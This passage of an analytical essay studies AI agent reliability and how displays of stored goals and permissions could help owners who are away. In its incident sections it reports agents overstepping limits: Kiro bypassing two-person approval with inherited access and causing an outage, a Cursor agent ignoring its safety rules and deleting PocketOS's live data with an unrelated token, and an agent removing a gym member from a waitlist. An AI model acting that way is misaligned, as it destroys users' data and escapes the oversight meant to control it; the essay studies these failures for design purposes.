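Even an agent that keeps to its goal may not do the same thing twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across the models, and many models were also sensitive to how an instruction was worded. The models chose similar types of action from run to run, but in varying order. An owner can therefore probably rely on a display more for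 what kinds of action her agent will take than for when it will take them.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines randomness, ambiguous instructions and changing plans as possible causes of this variation. An owner can reduce the ambiguity by writing a clearer goal but has little control over the other two.

### More time, more people and nobody watching

An agent's goal can become outdated just because time has passed, whereas a vehicle's set speed means the same thing an hour later, even if the road has changed. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a user returns to an old conversation after a long gap, with earlier bookings and preparation notes still on record. They kept the conversation the same and varied only the date of the user's return and how the agent learned of it. They concluded that keeping up depends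 on using awareness of the time to update plans, so an agent may correctly identify the month as October and still work from a plan it made in March.

The long delay also gives a display more chances to show a stored setting before it takes effect. A driver who presses "resume" has a second or two before the speed rises much, while an agent that has stored a goal for months can remind its owner weeks before the goal next matters.

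A driver can always see the display but also has to watch the road. An agent's owner who is away sees nothing until she returns, and although she can then read for as long as she likes, she probably won't read for long. *Calm Agent* (2026), a paper arguing for a new approach to agent interfaces, points out that a task may run for hours while its user gives it only a few seconds of attention at a time. It proposes as a standard that users should be able to understand the state of a task without reviewing its full history.

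More people can change an agent's settings, too. A speed stored in a car's memory was normally set by someone driving it, but a stranger can sometimes change an agent's settings remotely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reached the dashboard of an AI trading agent and queued instructions to move funds, which nobody saw until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

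An agent can also gain authority without anyone editing a setting. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro used that access to bypass the rule that two people must approve a production change, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. A list of the permissions people had deliberately given Kiro might not have included the inherited access.

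### What changes as autonomy rises

Wang and colleagues drew these cases from 695 reported incidents in two public databases and sorted them into 12 types of failure between people and AI agents. They classed 453 incidents as low-autonomy because a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent acted on its own between the points where a person was involved.

All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, the failure was often a wrong or unwanted output that the user could see and reject. At high autonomy, it was more often something the agent had already done, sometimes to people who had never used it. One agent, while testing a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore her place.

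The clearest contrast was in incidents classed as "no timely intervention", in which the failure is visible but nobody has a real chance to stop it. Of these 60 incidents, 54 happened at high autonomy. The counts come from reports by journalists and others, so they do not measure how often such failures occur. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products.

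One of the 54 is the deletion of a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This erased the live customer data and the latest backups in about nine seconds.

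The car in the earlier example took almost exactly as long to accelerate from 30 to 70 mph as the deletion took. Its driver could have braked at any point to limit its speed. Crane had no similar chance to intervene, because a single request to Railway started the deletion and Railway did not ask anyone to confirm it.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the newest backup PocketOS could recover at first was three months old. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Whether anyone could undo the deletion therefore depended on Railway, and more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether it could be undone.

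PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, which it did not follow, so a panel displaying them would not have helped. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority to delete volumes. Crane said that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that he would never have stored it had he known. His claim is plausible, though made in hindsight. A warning might have helped if it had appeared when Railway created the token, or on a list of every credential the agent could reach, not just the access Crane had knowingly allowed.

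The table covers nine of the 12 types. The other three have little to do with stored settings: people not realising that they are dealing with an AI, not knowing where its information came from, and becoming dependent on it. The counts come from Wang and colleagues, and an incident can count under more than one type. They did not test any displays, so the last column is a judgement based on their definitions and cases.

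| Failure | Incidents (at high autonomy) | What a display of settings could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 (19) | Show queued instructions and next actions |
| Overextended authority | 44 (28) | Show old permissions with their purpose and end date |
| Going beyond the request | 261 (91) | Show what the agent may do next to what the user asked for |
| Behavioural drift | 56 (13) | Show the goal next to recent actions, so the owner can compare them |
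| No effective repair | 42 (20) | Warn beforehand that an action is irreversible |
| Undetected error | 152 (38) | Little, because someone has to check the work itself |
| Insufficient control | 81 (36) | Little, because the user needs a working limit or pause |
| No timely intervention | 60 (54) | Nothing once the action has begun |
| Failed stop or handover | 42 (17) | Nothing, because the stop command has to work |

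A display is most likely to help in the first two rows. The attacker's instructions to the trading agent were waiting in a queue, where the owner could have seen them. In the third row, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He could have learned of this risk from the line "may buy things with your card" if he had read it before asking. In the last two rows, the owner already knows that something is wrong.

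### An agent can stop and ask

Unlike a car, an agent can usually stop between actions without causing harm. *Sidekick* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate a computer through its screen on a person's behalf. When the user returns to the agent, the interface summarizes what it did in the background, as text or as narration with matching screenshots. The agent stays paused while the summary plays.

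A cruise control cannot hold a car still in the middle of a motorway while the driver reads its stored settings. The nearest equivalent is in stopped traffic, where some systems wait for the driver before moving off.

A pause also lets the owner preview an action, which can partly solve the problem of predicting what an agent will do. Nobody can reliably tell from the goal "answer customers within a day" what an agent will write. But once it has written a reply, ordinary software can show the text to the owner, wait for her approval, and send exactly that text. The stored message is then the setting that matters, and she can predict the action from it as well as a driver can predict a car's speed from the set speed. Previews of later steps are less reliable because those steps depend on what happens in the meantime.

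Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should also show whether anyone can reverse the action, and how. For PocketOS, such a request might have read "delete this volume, including live customer data and all its backups; cannot be undone", and Crane would very probably have refused it.

Requiring an answer is only a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip an approval step, that the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, and that people may come to approve everything. Many of Yan's participants already approved too readily. Waiting for an answer also delays the work when the owner is away, so it makes sense to require answers only for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

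### A shop owner returns after two weeks

In this invented example, the owner of a garden shop goes on holiday on Sunday 31 May and returns on Sunday 14 June. She leaves her nephew Sam in charge, with an agent that has three standing goals: keep at least 30 watering cans in stock, answer customers' emails within a day, and cut the price of last year's garden chairs by 10 percent every Monday until they sell.

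The agent also has fourteen standing permissions. It has never used two of them, which let it read her calendar and post on the shop's social media account. A third, which lets it delete pages and pictures from the website, dates from a redesign that finished in April.

On the day she leaves, Sam changes the weekly price cut to 30 percent. After two cuts, a £40 chair now costs £19.60, instead of the £32.40 it would have cost with cuts of 10 percent. At 9 am on Monday the agent will cut the price to £13.72, less than the £18 she paid for the chair.

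Suppose the agent shows her a full list of its settings when she opens it on Sunday evening. One of the 17 lines reads "cut the price of last year's garden chairs by 30 percent every Monday until they sell". If she reads that far and remembers choosing 10 percent, she will notice the change. She still has to look up the current price and work out tomorrow's.

A short summary could show her this instead:

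| | |
|---|---|
| Changed while you were away | Sam raised the weekly price cut on garden chairs from 10% to 30% (31 May) |
| Next actions | Monday, 9 am: cut garden chairs from £19.60 to £13.72. Monday, noon: order 60 watering cans for £420 |
| Permissions about to expire | Refunds of up to £50, on Friday |

The summary is much better for the chairs because she can read in a few seconds what changed, who changed it and what the consequence is. The agent could also hold the price cut until she answers, since a day's delay would do her little harm.

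But the summary leaves out the permission to delete parts of the website, because nobody changed it, it has no end date and no planned action uses it. The PocketOS token would have been missing from such a summary for the same reasons. The full list includes the permission, but she would have to pick it out from fourteen permissions and remember that the redesign is over. One more line in the summary would help: "Not used for 30 days: 3 permissions, including deleting website pages". The full list can then go behind a link for the rare times she wants it.

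It also matters who writes the summary. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports a small trial in which an agent stopped partway through moving a set of database tables and later resumed from a note. To resume correctly, it needed a setting it had discovered along the way. When the agent chose what to put in the note, it succeeded in all 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50, and 1 of 20 with 200. When it was given a checklist of facts to include, it succeeded in all 20 runs at each size. An agent read those notes, but an owner cannot use a missing fact either. The shop's software should therefore fill in fixed headings from its own records of changes, schedules and permissions, instead of asking the agent for whatever seems important.

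### A test of the two displays

An experiment could compare the full list and the short summary with no display. Participants would set up a simulated shop agent and return two weeks later, after they had had time to forget the settings. Each would see the shop's ordinary screen with the list, the summary or neither, and could ignore any display. They would then predict which of several actions the agent would take in a given situation and state how sure they were, before watching what it did. Confident wrong predictions would be the closest measure of surprise.

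The researchers would script the agent's actions in advance, as Yan did, so that every group saw the same behaviour. They should not ask only about actions listed in the summary, because participants could copy those answers. Half the questions could cover unlisted actions, such as the agent's response to an unexpected email from a customer. They should report the two halves separately. If wrong predictions fell from 30 to 10 percent for listed actions but stayed at 30 percent for the rest, the average of 20 percent would hide that the summary had helped only with the listed actions.

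Suppose that 30 percent of people predict wrongly without a display, and that a display worth having would reduce this to 20 percent. The 30 percent is an assumption, because no study of agents has measured it. With one prediction from each person, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)²

n = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, which limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary in the two groups. Three groups would need about 870 people. If a fifth of the recruits failed to return after two weeks, the researchers would need to recruit nearly 1,090.

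That is enough to compare one display with none. Comparing all three groups with each other, with a standard correction for making three comparisons, raises the number to about 390 per group. Detecting a difference between the two displays could take far more people, about 900 per group if one led to 20 percent wrong predictions and the other to 15.

Asking each person for several predictions would reduce these numbers, but not proportionally, because someone who misunderstands the agent once will probably do so again. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, six predictions from one person provide as much information as single predictions from three people, and about 97 people per group would be enough for the original comparison. Participants should make all six predictions before they see any outcome, since the first unexpected outcome would make them more careful.

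A scripted agent always does what the display shows, which makes both displays look better than they would with a real agent. A second round should therefore use a real agent and separately count the wrong predictions people make because they trusted a displayed goal that the agent did not follow.
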